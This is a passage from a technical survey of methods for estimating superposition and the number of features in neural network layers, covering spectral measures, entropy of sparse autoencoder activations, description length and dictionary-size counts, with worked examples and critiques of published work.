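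The covariance matrix cannot distinguish these cases because it records only how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the pentagon's features are rare and can take any value between 0 and 1, most of the nonzero activation vectors lie on five line segments that start at the origin. For two rare orthogonal features, most lie on two such segments. A plot of the activations would show this difference. Del Giudice points out that a spectrum describes data completely only if the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. The activations of sparse features are far from normal, which is why an SAE may be able to find features that the covariance matrix cannot reveal.

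Bereska and colleagues tried to use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of SAE latents to find latents that always become active together. Such latents are probably fragments of one feature and should count only once. They abandoned the approach because, they argue, the matrix has rank at most $m$, however many latents there are.

That argument is correct for the activations and for any linear function of them, but not for latents that have passed through a ReLU. The ReLU decoder described earlier for the pentagon can serve as a small SAE with five latents. When each feature is independently on 1% of the time, the five latents are almost uncorrelated, and their covariance matrix has a participation ratio of about 5.0, although the layer has only two dimensions. So a spectral count can exceed the width once a nonlinear decoder has separated the features. But the count then depends on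 what the decoder has learned, so a poor dictionary would give a wrong count.

### The Superposition Index

A spectral count is more useful as a denominator. Features per dimension divides by the width $m$, which assumes that the features have the whole layer available. Sometimes they occupy only a small part of it. Pertl and colleagues therefore divide by the effective rank of the feature directions:

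$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\text{number of features found}}{\mathrm{erank}(W)}$$

Pertl and colleagues call this the Superposition Index. The numerator includes only properties that they named in advance and could detect in the layer. In their graph neural networks, for example, one property was whether a node belonged to a ring of three nodes. They trained a linear probe for each property and counted the property as found if the probe could rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's weights, rescaled to length one, are the feature direction.

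For the pentagon, both singular values of $W$ are $\sqrt{2.5}$, so the effective rank is 2 and the index is 2.5, the same as features per dimension. The two measures differ when a layer has unused dimensions. Three features arranged in an equilateral triangle in a ten-dimensional layer have 0.3 features per dimension but an index of 1.5. Pertl and colleagues found this in trained networks, where four kinds of ring often had an index above 1 in layers with 16 dimensions because some of their directions nearly coincided.

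Such layers may have fewer than 16 usable dimensions. If a neuron's input to the final ReLU is negative on every example, its output is always zero and the layer loses a dimension. In some of their networks, the rank of the activations was lower than the number of features, so features had to share dimensions even though the layer had enough neurons for each to have its own.

The index uses the spectrum of the directions, not of the activations, so it doesn't depend directly on how often each feature is active. The table compares the two spectra for uncorrelated features with directions of length one. The features have equal variance except in the row marked otherwise.

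| Arrangement | Features | PR of activations | Effective rank of $W$ | Superposition Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal directions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two directions at 60 degrees | 2 | 1.6 | 1.93 | 1.04 |
| Antipodal pair plus one orthogonal direction | 3 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 1.52 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pentagon, one feature with ten times the variance | 5 | 1.42 | 2 | 2.5 |

If we divided the number of features by the participation ratio of the activations instead, the last pentagon would score 3.5, even though its directions are the same as those in the row above.

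The index can exceed 1 even when there are no more features than dimensions, because it rises whenever the directions spread unevenly over the space they span. The two directions at 60 degrees score 1.04, and at 10 degrees they would score 1.51, although a linear decoder can recover both features exactly in either case. The index also has the same value for four evenly spaced lines in a plane as for two coinciding pairs at right angles. Welch-normalized overlap, which Pertl and colleagues report alongside the index, has the same limitation.

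Pertl and colleagues also find directions in a second way. They average the activation vectors of the graphs in each class, then subtract the mean of these class averages before calculating the effective rank. This removes a component that all the classes share, but it also removes one dimension, which changes the scale of the index. If $k$ class averages are orthogonal and equally long, their effective rank becomes $k - 1$ and the index is $k/(k-1)$ instead of 1. The index is then 1.07 for 16 classes but 2 for two classes, the same as for an antipodal pair.

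The biggest limitation is that the numerator counts only the features a researcher tests. A layer might represent a thousand features in 20 dimensions, but a researcher who tested only two of them, and found them orthogonal, would get an index of 1. The index measures how the tested features share the dimensions they occupy, and the layer as a whole could have far more superposition.

### Intrinsic dimension

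People sometimes confuse the participation ratio and effective rank with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the shape that the data form. Activations spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each one. Their participation ratio is 2, because they vary equally along two perpendicular directions. In the experiment with monkeys, time and the angle of the reach specified each pattern of average activity, so the patterns formed a surface with an intrinsic dimension of at most 2. But the surface curved through enough directions to give the patterns a participation ratio of 7.1 in one animal.

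The participation ratio can also be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A cigar-shaped cloud of points has an intrinsic dimension of 3, but its participation ratio is close to 1 if nearly all of its variance lies along its length.

Intrinsic dimension cannot exceed $m$ either, and in a layer with sparse features it reflects how many features are active at once. Suppose the pentagon's features are each active 5% of the time, with values between 0 and 1. About 90% of the nonzero activation vectors then have exactly one active feature and lie on one of the five line segments. The local intrinsic dimension at those points is 1 and the layer's participation ratio is 2, although the layer represents five features.

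In a layer with 768 dimensions and 34 features active at a time, the local dimension would normally be 34 whether the layer represented 1,000 features or a million. But it would be hard to measure. Estimators such as TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, need neighbours on the same part of the shape, but two inputs would hardly ever activate the same 34 features.

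Noise is also a problem because it spreads points in every direction at very short distances. Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on synthetic data with a known local dimension, and its estimate was much too high. They got close to the correct value by applying their corrected participation ratio to small neighbourhoods. They used two measurements of each point, with separate noise in each, so that they could cancel the effect of the noise.

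## Entropy of sparse autoencoder activations

An SAE can have many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so an effective number calculated from its latents can exceed the layer's width, which a spectral count of the activations cannot do. Bereska and colleagues use such a number to estimate superposition in networks whose features are unknown.

They train an SAE on one layer, run it on many inputs, and add up the absolute activity of each latent. Dividing by the sum over all latents gives each latent's share of the total:

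$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

Here $z_{i,s}$ is the activity of latent $i$ on input $s$. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares, which makes it a Hill number of order 1. The superposition score $\psi$ divides $F$ by the layer's width:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{m}$$

If an SAE finds the pentagon's five features and they are equally active, each share is 1/5, so $F = 5$ and $\psi = 2.5$. Bereska and colleagues also use five features in two neurons as an illustration. They usually make the dictionary four times as wide as the layer. Since $F$ cannot exceed the dictionary width, $\psi$ is then at most 4.

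Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. On this reading, a layer with $\psi = 2$ simulates two "virtual neurons" for each actual neuron. A layer has enough neurons to keep its features apart as long as $\psi$ is at most 1. Above that, it has to compress them lossily, which is how they define superposition.

### Why entropy, and why activity

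Bereska and colleagues measure activity instead of the lengths of the SAE's directions because a dictionary may contain dead latents, which have a direction but are never active. Entropy also requires no cut-off for which latents count, since each contributes according to its share of the total activity.

They also argue that certain mathematical properties single out Shannon entropy as the right basis for a feature count. One claimed property, that adding a feature always raises the count, is false. When a sixth feature is added to five equally active ones, $F$ falls below 5 if the new feature accounts for more than about 42% of the total activity. If it accounts for 90%, $F$ is 1.6.

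The entropies of independent distributions also add, so their exponentials multiply. Combining a distribution over three equally likely outcomes with an independent one over four gives 12, which is the correct number of pairs. But a layer with one group of three features and another group of four has only seven features.

Bereska and colleagues use a latent's total activity, rather than its squared activity or the number of inputs on which it is active, because of the SAE's training penalty, $\lambda(|z_1| + \dots + |z_K|)$. They treat total activity as a limited resource divided among the latents, so a latent's share shows how much of the layer's capacity it uses. They derive a formula where each latent's activity equals its contribution to the reconstruction divided by $\lambda$. If this formula were correct, $\lambda$ would cancel out of the shares.

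Minimizing their loss gives a different formula. Let $r_i$ be what remains of the activation vector after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the direction $u_i$ has length one, the best value for an active latent is

$$z_i = u_i \cdot r_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose a larger fraction of their activity. Suppose two latents are active equally often but never together, and would have values of 1 and 0.2 without a penalty. $F$ is then 1.57. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the values fall to 0.95 and 0.15, and $F$ falls to 1.49. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the weaker latent's value falls to 0, and $F$ is 1. The shares therefore depend partly on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

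### From code length to neurons

Interpreting $F$ as a number of neurons relies on Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem applies to a source that emits one symbol at a time, where symbol $i$ has probability $p_i$. No lossless code can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the source's entropy in bits, but a good code can come arbitrarily close.

For four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have an average length of 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy. $F$ is 3.36, as in the earlier example with the same fractions, so a long message from this source has about as many likely versions as a message of the same length written with 3.36 equally likely symbols. Bereska and colleagues also describe $F$, accurately, as an effective alphabet size. But the code still needs four codewords, and the theorem limits the number of bits, not the number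 of channels or neurons.

SAE latents also differ from symbols because several can be active on the same input. The share $p_i$ is the probability that a randomly chosen unit of activity belongs to latent $i$, not the probability that latent $i$ is active. Five independent on/off features carry 0.40 bits of information per input if each is on 1% of the time, 1.43 bits at 5%, and 5 bits at 50%. $F$ is 5 in all three cases because the five features have equal shares.

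The number of neurons a layer needs depends heavily on how many features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* relates this to a classical result on recovering sparse signals. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are active, a width proportional to $k \log(d/k)$ is enough to recover them exactly, given suitable directions and a nonlinear decoder. But $F$ doesn't depend on $k$. For 16,384 equally active features, it is 16,384 whether one or a hundred are active at a time.

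The precision of the neurons matters too. Suppose a neuron's values lie between $-R$ and $R$, and two values can be told apart only if they differ by at least $\delta$. Shi and colleagues point out that $m$ such neurons can carry at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ different messages, but that with unlimited precision, the number of neurons doesn't limit the number of messages. For example, if only one of five on/off features can be on at a time, a single neuron could show which one is on by taking the value 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A lookup table would then recover all five features from that value without error.

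The claim about neurons is partly right if each latent is a separate feature. $F$ is never larger than the number of active latents, so a layer with fewer than $F$ neurons has more features than dimensions, and some feature directions must overlap. But overlap does not always cause loss, and a layer with $F$ neurons may still have too few to avoid overlap.

### Five features that count as fewer than two

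The pentagon is a counterexample to both of these inferences. If its features are on/off and no two are ever on together, the ReLU decoder described earlier recovers all five exactly, so an SAE can too. If the features are also equally common, $\psi$ is 2.5, even though the layer loses no information about them.

Now suppose one feature is on for 36% of inputs and the other four for 1% each. The shares are 0.9 and four times 0.025, which gives

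$$F = \exp(-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 4 \times 0.025 \ln 0.025) = \exp(0.464) = 1.59$$

and $\psi = 0.80$. According to Bereska and colleagues' interpretation, this layer has neurons to spare. But it still represents five features in two dimensions, every pair still overlaps, and the decoder still recovers every feature exactly. Giving each feature a direction at right angles to the others would take five neurons, not 1.59.

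For the same shares, the Hill number of order 0 is 5 and that of order 2 is 1.23.

Bereska and colleagues give a similar example but don't draw this conclusion. They write that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features but need only 50 effective ones if most are rarely active. In a layer of 100 neurons, $\psi$ would then be 0.5, even though 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 100 dimensions. Rare features are also the easiest to put in superposition, so a measure that discounts them may miss much of the superposition.

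$F$ can also be too high. If five latents are always active together with equal values, one neuron could carry all the information in them, but $F$ is 5.

The measure can also overstate superposition when neurons take negative values. A latent with a ReLU cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one neuron that takes both positive and negative values. Suppose a layer has $m$ independent neurons whose values are symmetric around zero and equally spread. An SAE can rebuild this layer exactly with $2m$ equally active latents, so $\psi$ is 2. That is correct if each neuron holds an antipodal pair of features, such as French on the positive side and dogs on the negative side, but too high if each neuron holds a single feature that can be positive or negative, because then there is no superposition.

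### Rescaling the latents

Multiplying a latent's activity by 36 and dividing its direction by 36 leaves its contribution to the reconstruction, $z_i u_i$, unchanged. Doing this to one of the pentagon's five equally active latents raises its share from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers the other four to 0.025 each. $F$ then falls from 5 to 1.59, even though the language model, the features and the reconstruction are the same.

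Bereska and colleagues' SAEs largely avoid this problem because, like the toy model, they use the same weights for encoding and decoding. If the encoder has separate weights, the researcher has to fix the scale another way, usually by giving every direction length one.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a different solution in its SAEs, with a training penalty that multiplies each latent's activity by the length of its direction, so rescaling a latent does not change the penalty. Replacing $|z_{i,s}|$ with $\lVert u_i \rVert\,|z_{i,s}|$ in the shares corrects the entropy measure in the same way.

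This correction makes the shares well defined, but a large contribution to the activation vector is still not necessarily important. A later layer can apply large weights to a small contribution and near-zero weights to a much larger one.

### Comparing scores

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of the assumptions behind their measure, including that each latent corresponds to one feature the network uses, that features combine by addition, that activity reflects importance, and that features contribute independent information. They expect real networks to violate these assumptions and warn that SAEs may split, merge, miss or invent features. They therefore recommend using the score to compare networks analysed with identical SAE settings, and describe it as a proxy for a representation's complexity, not a literal count.

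Identical SAE settings do not make $\psi$ comparable between layers if the features have different frequencies. A layer with two orthogonal, equally active features has $\psi = 1$, while the pentagon with one dominant feature has $\psi = 0.80$. Even if both SAEs are perfect, $\psi$ ranks the layer without superposition above the one with it.

The comparison works better when both layers receive the same inputs. Suppose a second layer receives the inputs that gave the pentagon a score of 0.80, but represents only the dominant feature and one of the rare ones, at right angles. Its shares are 0.973 and 0.027, so its score is 0.57, correctly below the pentagon's. The correct ordering depends on the two layers representing the features they have in common at similar relative strengths.

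Training can change those strengths. Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test whether adversarial training reduces superposition in image classifiers. The number of effective features sometimes doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. A fall could mean that the network dropped features, or that it kept them all but concentrated its activity in a few. $F$ alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so it would help to also report the number of active latents and the distribution of shares.

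If the latents are good candidates for distinct features, a score above 1 is evidence of superposition, because there must be more latents than dimensions, but a score below 1 is not evidence against it. A difference between two scores shows that activity is spread more evenly over the latents in one case than in the other. Connecting this to the number of features requires further evidence.

### Description length

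Entropy can also be used to choose between dictionaries. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine using an SAE to send a layer's activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the SAE's dictionary once, then the latents for each input, and the total number of bits sent is the description length. Among SAEs whose error is within a chosen tolerance, Ayonrinde et al. prefer the one with the shortest description length.

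Ayonrinde and colleagues use the source coding theorem for its intended purpose, since their result is a number of bits. They calculate an entropy for each latent from how often it takes each of its possible values, then add these entropies up. Bereska and colleagues instead calculate a single entropy from the latents' shares of total activity. The table compares the two methods for on/off features, assuming that an SAE recovers the features exactly and leaving out the bits needed to encode the dictionary once.

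| Arrangement | $F$ | $\psi$ | Description length, bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal features, each on 5% of the time | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Two orthogonal features, each on 16% | 2 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Pentagon, each feature on 1% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon, each feature on 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| Pentagon, one feature on 36% and four on 1% | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Description length can be used to choose the dictionary width. The number of active latents in the SAE with the shortest description is then an estimate of $d$, and dividing it by $m$ gives features per dimension. Description length does not measure superposition directly either, because its calculation does not use the layer's width, and two orthogonal features can take as many bits as five overlapping ones.

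The method relies on a trade-off. A simple code sends each active latent's value, using $B$ bits, and its position in the dictionary, using $\log_2 K$ bits. If $L_0$ latents are active on average, the description length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 K)$$

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same accuracy, but takes more bits to identify each one. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per value, describing the active latents takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the values of the layer's 768 neurons at the same precision.

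They also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is active at a time. They calculate a description length of 13,993 bits, but they multiply the two terms that their formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

The comparison with sending the neurons is weaker than it looks, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair. If the neurons were sent with the same error, an ideal code would need at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07)$, or 1.9 bits, per neuron. That makes about 1,470 bits in total, nearly the same as for the SAE, although a better code could also shorten the SAE's description.

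The experiment compared SAEs of different widths that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. The latents of narrow dictionaries were small fragments of digits, and those of very wide ones resembled whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. This result is encouraging for images, but it does not show that the method finds the number of features in a network's layer.

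Correlated features can mislead it. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions are each on 10% of the time. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it. The description length depends on how often the features occur together:

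| Both features on | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 9% of the time | 0.94 bits | 0.60 bits |

When the features are independent, the shortest description correctly uses two latents. When they nearly always occur together, it uses three, so the estimate of $d$ is too high. However, if all directions have length one, using three latents for the strongly correlated features lowers $F$ from 2 to 1.63, because the latent for both features accounts for most of the total activation.

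An earlier version of the idea, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), also counted the information needed to store the dictionary. The researchers projected sparse synthetic data into 32 dimensions, fitted dictionaries of various sizes, and estimated the total information needed to store each dictionary and its sparse code. When they plotted this total against the reconstruction error, the curve turned back at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. They called the result preliminary and suggested that finding the same turn in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

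Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) extend the method to features with more than one dimension in *Structuring Sparsity*. They group dictionary directions into blocks, so that all the directions in a block become active together. Their description length has four parts: which blocks are active, the values within them, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, whose length is divided by the number of inputs. Counting the error lets them compare dictionaries that differ in reconstruction accuracy.

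Blocks save bits because the sender identifies all the directions in a block at once. If each block contains four directions, choosing 8 of 8,192 blocks takes about 89 bits, while choosing 32 of the 32,768 directions individually takes about 362. The sender also has to transmit values for every direction in a chosen block, so very large blocks are wasteful.

On the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity that Fel and colleagues tried. Blocks of two to four directions worked best. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used only about three on average. An ordinary SAE would therefore use several latents where the shorter description uses one block, so counting latents would overstate the number of features.

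*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes a criterion that does not depend on how common each feature is. It considers activations that are sums of a few directions from a dictionary that satisfies certain mathematical conditions. Its central theorem is that any dictionary with fewer directions that still describes every activation exactly must use twice as many directions for some activations.

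In the pentagon example, if only one feature is ever on, each activation vector needs only one of the five directions. Without $w_1$, a vector along $w_1$ needs both $w_2$ and $w_5$, since $w_2 + w_5 = 0.618\,w_1$. The criterion therefore gives five features, even when one accounts for 90% of the activity. But if two features can be on together, some inputs already need two directions from the full dictionary, and the four directions other than $w_1$ can describe any vector in the plane using at most two. Removing $w_1$ then makes the dictionary no worse by this criterion, so the criterion no longer identifies five features.

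## Estimating the number of features from dictionary size

One can also estimate features per dimension without entropy or description length, by dividing the number of live latents in an SAE's dictionary (those active on at least some inputs) by the layer's width $m$.

Because the researcher chooses the dictionary width $K$, this count is informative about the network only if it stops rising as the dictionary gets wider.

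### Looking for the right size

Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes an early attempt to find that stopping point. Its main tool is the mean max cosine similarity between two dictionaries. If the smaller dictionary has $K$ directions $u_k$, the larger has directions $u'_l$, and all of them have length one, then

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_{l}\,(u_k \cdot u'_l)$$

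A value of 1 means that every direction in the smaller dictionary has an exact copy in the larger one. The researchers reasoned that there is only one correct set of features, so two dictionaries that are both wide enough should contain it and agree. A dictionary that is too narrow should contain mixtures of features, and it should match the others poorly because features can be mixed in many ways.

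The test used data with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Agreement between dictionaries was high near the correct size. Dead latents were a second clue, since they almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than the data had features.

But agreement can also be high when a dictionary is too small. If an SAE learns the most common features and ignores the rest, a wider dictionary will also contain each of its directions. For example, a dictionary containing only three of the pentagon's directions has an MMCS of 1 with the full set of five.

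On a language model with 31 million parameters, the two clues were inconsistent. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, so there was no clear peak in agreement. Even the largest dictionaries, with about 100,000 latents, had no dead latents. The researchers took this as "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. However, they describe training the SAEs on the neurons inside a layer, and a standard GPT-2 design has four times as many of these as residual dimensions, which would give about 100 features per neuron.

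Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later regretted publishing the figure. He suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The researchers had also divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, so the penalty was weaker for wider dictionaries, and this may be why no latents died.

In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the experiment on a much smaller language model. They very tentatively estimated that a layer of 64 neurons represented 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They marked six of 31 randomly sampled latents as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, which suggests that some latents were still mixtures of features.

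### From thousands of latents to millions

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a single layer of 512 neurons, or 1 to 256 latents per neuron. The researchers studied the 4,096-latent dictionary most closely. Of its latents, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Excluding both groups leaves 7.1 latents per neuron. Wider dictionaries kept producing more latents, and rarer ones, so the researchers concluded that they had not exhausted the layer's features. They also suggested that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

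Latents that rarely activate can inflate the count. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and a single input activated 95% of them. Counting them as live would more than double the estimate. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread attributes such clusters to the sparsity penalty, which kills latents before they reach a useful direction.

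In 2024, dictionaries reached millions of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) trained one on OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Language model | Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
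| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Neither company has published the width of its model's layers, so outsiders cannot convert these counts into features per dimension. Templeton and colleagues did not think they had found every feature. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

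Contrary to the reasoning of the 2022 report, dead latents are a poor sign that a dictionary is wide enough, because they often indicate a training problem. Claude's largest dictionary had many dead latents, yet the missing boroughs show that the SAE had not run out of features to learn. GPT-4's SAE had far fewer because its training included measures to keep latents alive. Anthropic's earlier work also found that the number of dead latents depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. When the researchers restarted dead latents partway through training, the SAE learned more interpretable ones.

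### Splitting, absorption and composition

A wider dictionary can also have more live latents without describing anything new. The best-known cause is feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broad one.

Anthropic's example concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, which responded to letters, to digits, and to strings that decode to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. At least one of the distinctions that the smallest dictionary missed affects the language model's predictions. The model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit cannot follow a single-digit token, and the latent for digits greatly lowers the score of digits as the next token.

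Other splits are harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The sparsity penalty may favour one latent for "the" in physics over separate latents for "the" and for physics. But the model may also have a feature for the combination, because that would let it predict the next word more sharply. The researchers thought this second explanation was at least partly right. If the sparsity penalty is the only cause, counting all hundred latents overestimates the number of features.

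In absorption, a specific latent replaces a more general one on some inputs. Suppose a layer has orthogonal directions of length one for "animal" and "dog". Every dog is an animal, so an accurate dictionary activates both latents on dogs, each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dog latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct a dog by itself with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The animal latent then activates on every animal except dogs.

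There are still two latents, so absorption need not change the count, but it makes them unreliable indicators of the features. For example, Anthropic found a latent for Arabic script that did not activate on the prefix "al-", and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

Composition occurs when a dictionary's latents represent combinations of features instead of the separate features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. If the six features have orthogonal directions in six dimensions, the layer has no superposition, but counting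 the nine latents as features would give 1.5 features per dimension.

The pentagon can also produce this error. Suppose its features are on/off and at most two are on at once. Two adjacent features together produce a vector of length 1.618, halfway between their directions. Two features 144 degrees apart produce a vector of length 0.618 in the direction of the feature between them. A dictionary with a latent for each feature and another halfway between each adjacent pair has ten directions, 36 degrees apart. A TopK SAE that keeps only the largest entry can then reconstruct every activation vector exactly with a single latent. All ten latents are live, so the estimate is 5 features per dimension, twice the correct value.

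### New information or a new description

Leask and colleagues tested how much of a dictionary's growth reflects new information. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. The table lists six of the SAEs.

| Dictionary width | Latents per dimension | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
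| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Their first method, SAE stitching, copies latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, Leask and colleagues call the latent novel, because it adds information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the narrower SAE already represented the same information, which is now added twice. They then use the reconstruction latent to replace the similar latents in the narrower SAE.

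Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary were novel compared with the first. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the narrower dictionary had no latent. Adding the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

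Chance differences between training runs could explain some of this novelty. But when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, only 6% of latents lacked a counterpart, against 43% here. If the remaining 879 latents represent the same information as the original 768, redescription accounts for only about 111 of the 768 extra latents. At this small size, most of the extra latents appear to represent new information.

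However, the cut-off can misclassify compositions. A latent that combines two orthogonal latents equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. An equal combination of three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even though it adds nothing new. The best cut-off also varies between SAEs, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

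Their second method, the meta-SAE, tests for composition more directly. It is an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, with about four meta-latents active for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

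They checked whether these descriptions were informative by showing GPT-4o-mini the meta-latents for one latent and asking it to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, which suggests that the wide dictionary partly consists of combinations of directions found in narrower ones.

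For this layer, the dictionary has 64 latents per dimension and the meta-SAE has only 3. The smaller number may not be closer to the truth, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions and so lost much of what distinguished the 49,152 latents. Even a perfect decomposition would not prove that the model lacks an Einstein feature. Anthropic's researchers suspected that related features have similar directions because they affect the model's predictions in similar ways, so a real Einstein feature could overlap with the directions for scientists and Germany.

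Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

### Many latents on one curved feature

A curved feature, or feature manifold, can also inflate the count. An SAE can approximate a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, with latents spaced around it, each active on one arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call this tiling. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept improving until the SAEs had dozens of latents. With 24 latents, one two-dimensional feature would be counted as 24 features, or 12 per dimension.

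The improvement is easy to calculate if only one latent is active at a time. Four evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of 18% of the squared radius, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. Some error always remains, so adding another latent could always reduce it further.

Whether this matters for a whole dictionary depends on how much those latents could reduce the loss on other features. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as dividing $K$ latents among features so as to minimize its total loss. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every feature is either on or off, each needs one latent, and the SAE learns the $K$ most common features. For curved features, they assume that $n$ latents reduce a feature's loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is small, the loss falls slowly as $n$ grows, so the SAE can assign many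 latents to a single feature.

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the number of latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows more slowly:

$$d_{\text{found}} \propto K^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature was enough to cause the problem. It was the most common feature, and all the others were on/off. The SAE had 100 million latents but found only 3 million features, so counting latents would overstate the number of features found by a factor of 33.

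The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. It therefore describes a layer in which features do not overlap, so a large latent count there would not be due to superposition.

Michaud and colleagues also found evidence against tiling. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs stopped tiling the shape, and their loss levelled off early. Real features may well vary in strength like this. They could not determine whether SAEs for real networks waste latents on curved features, because nobody knows the features' true frequencies or shapes. They suggest looking for neighbouring latents with nearly identical directions, which should appear if many latents tile a feature with few dimensions.

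### The sparse-parity plateau

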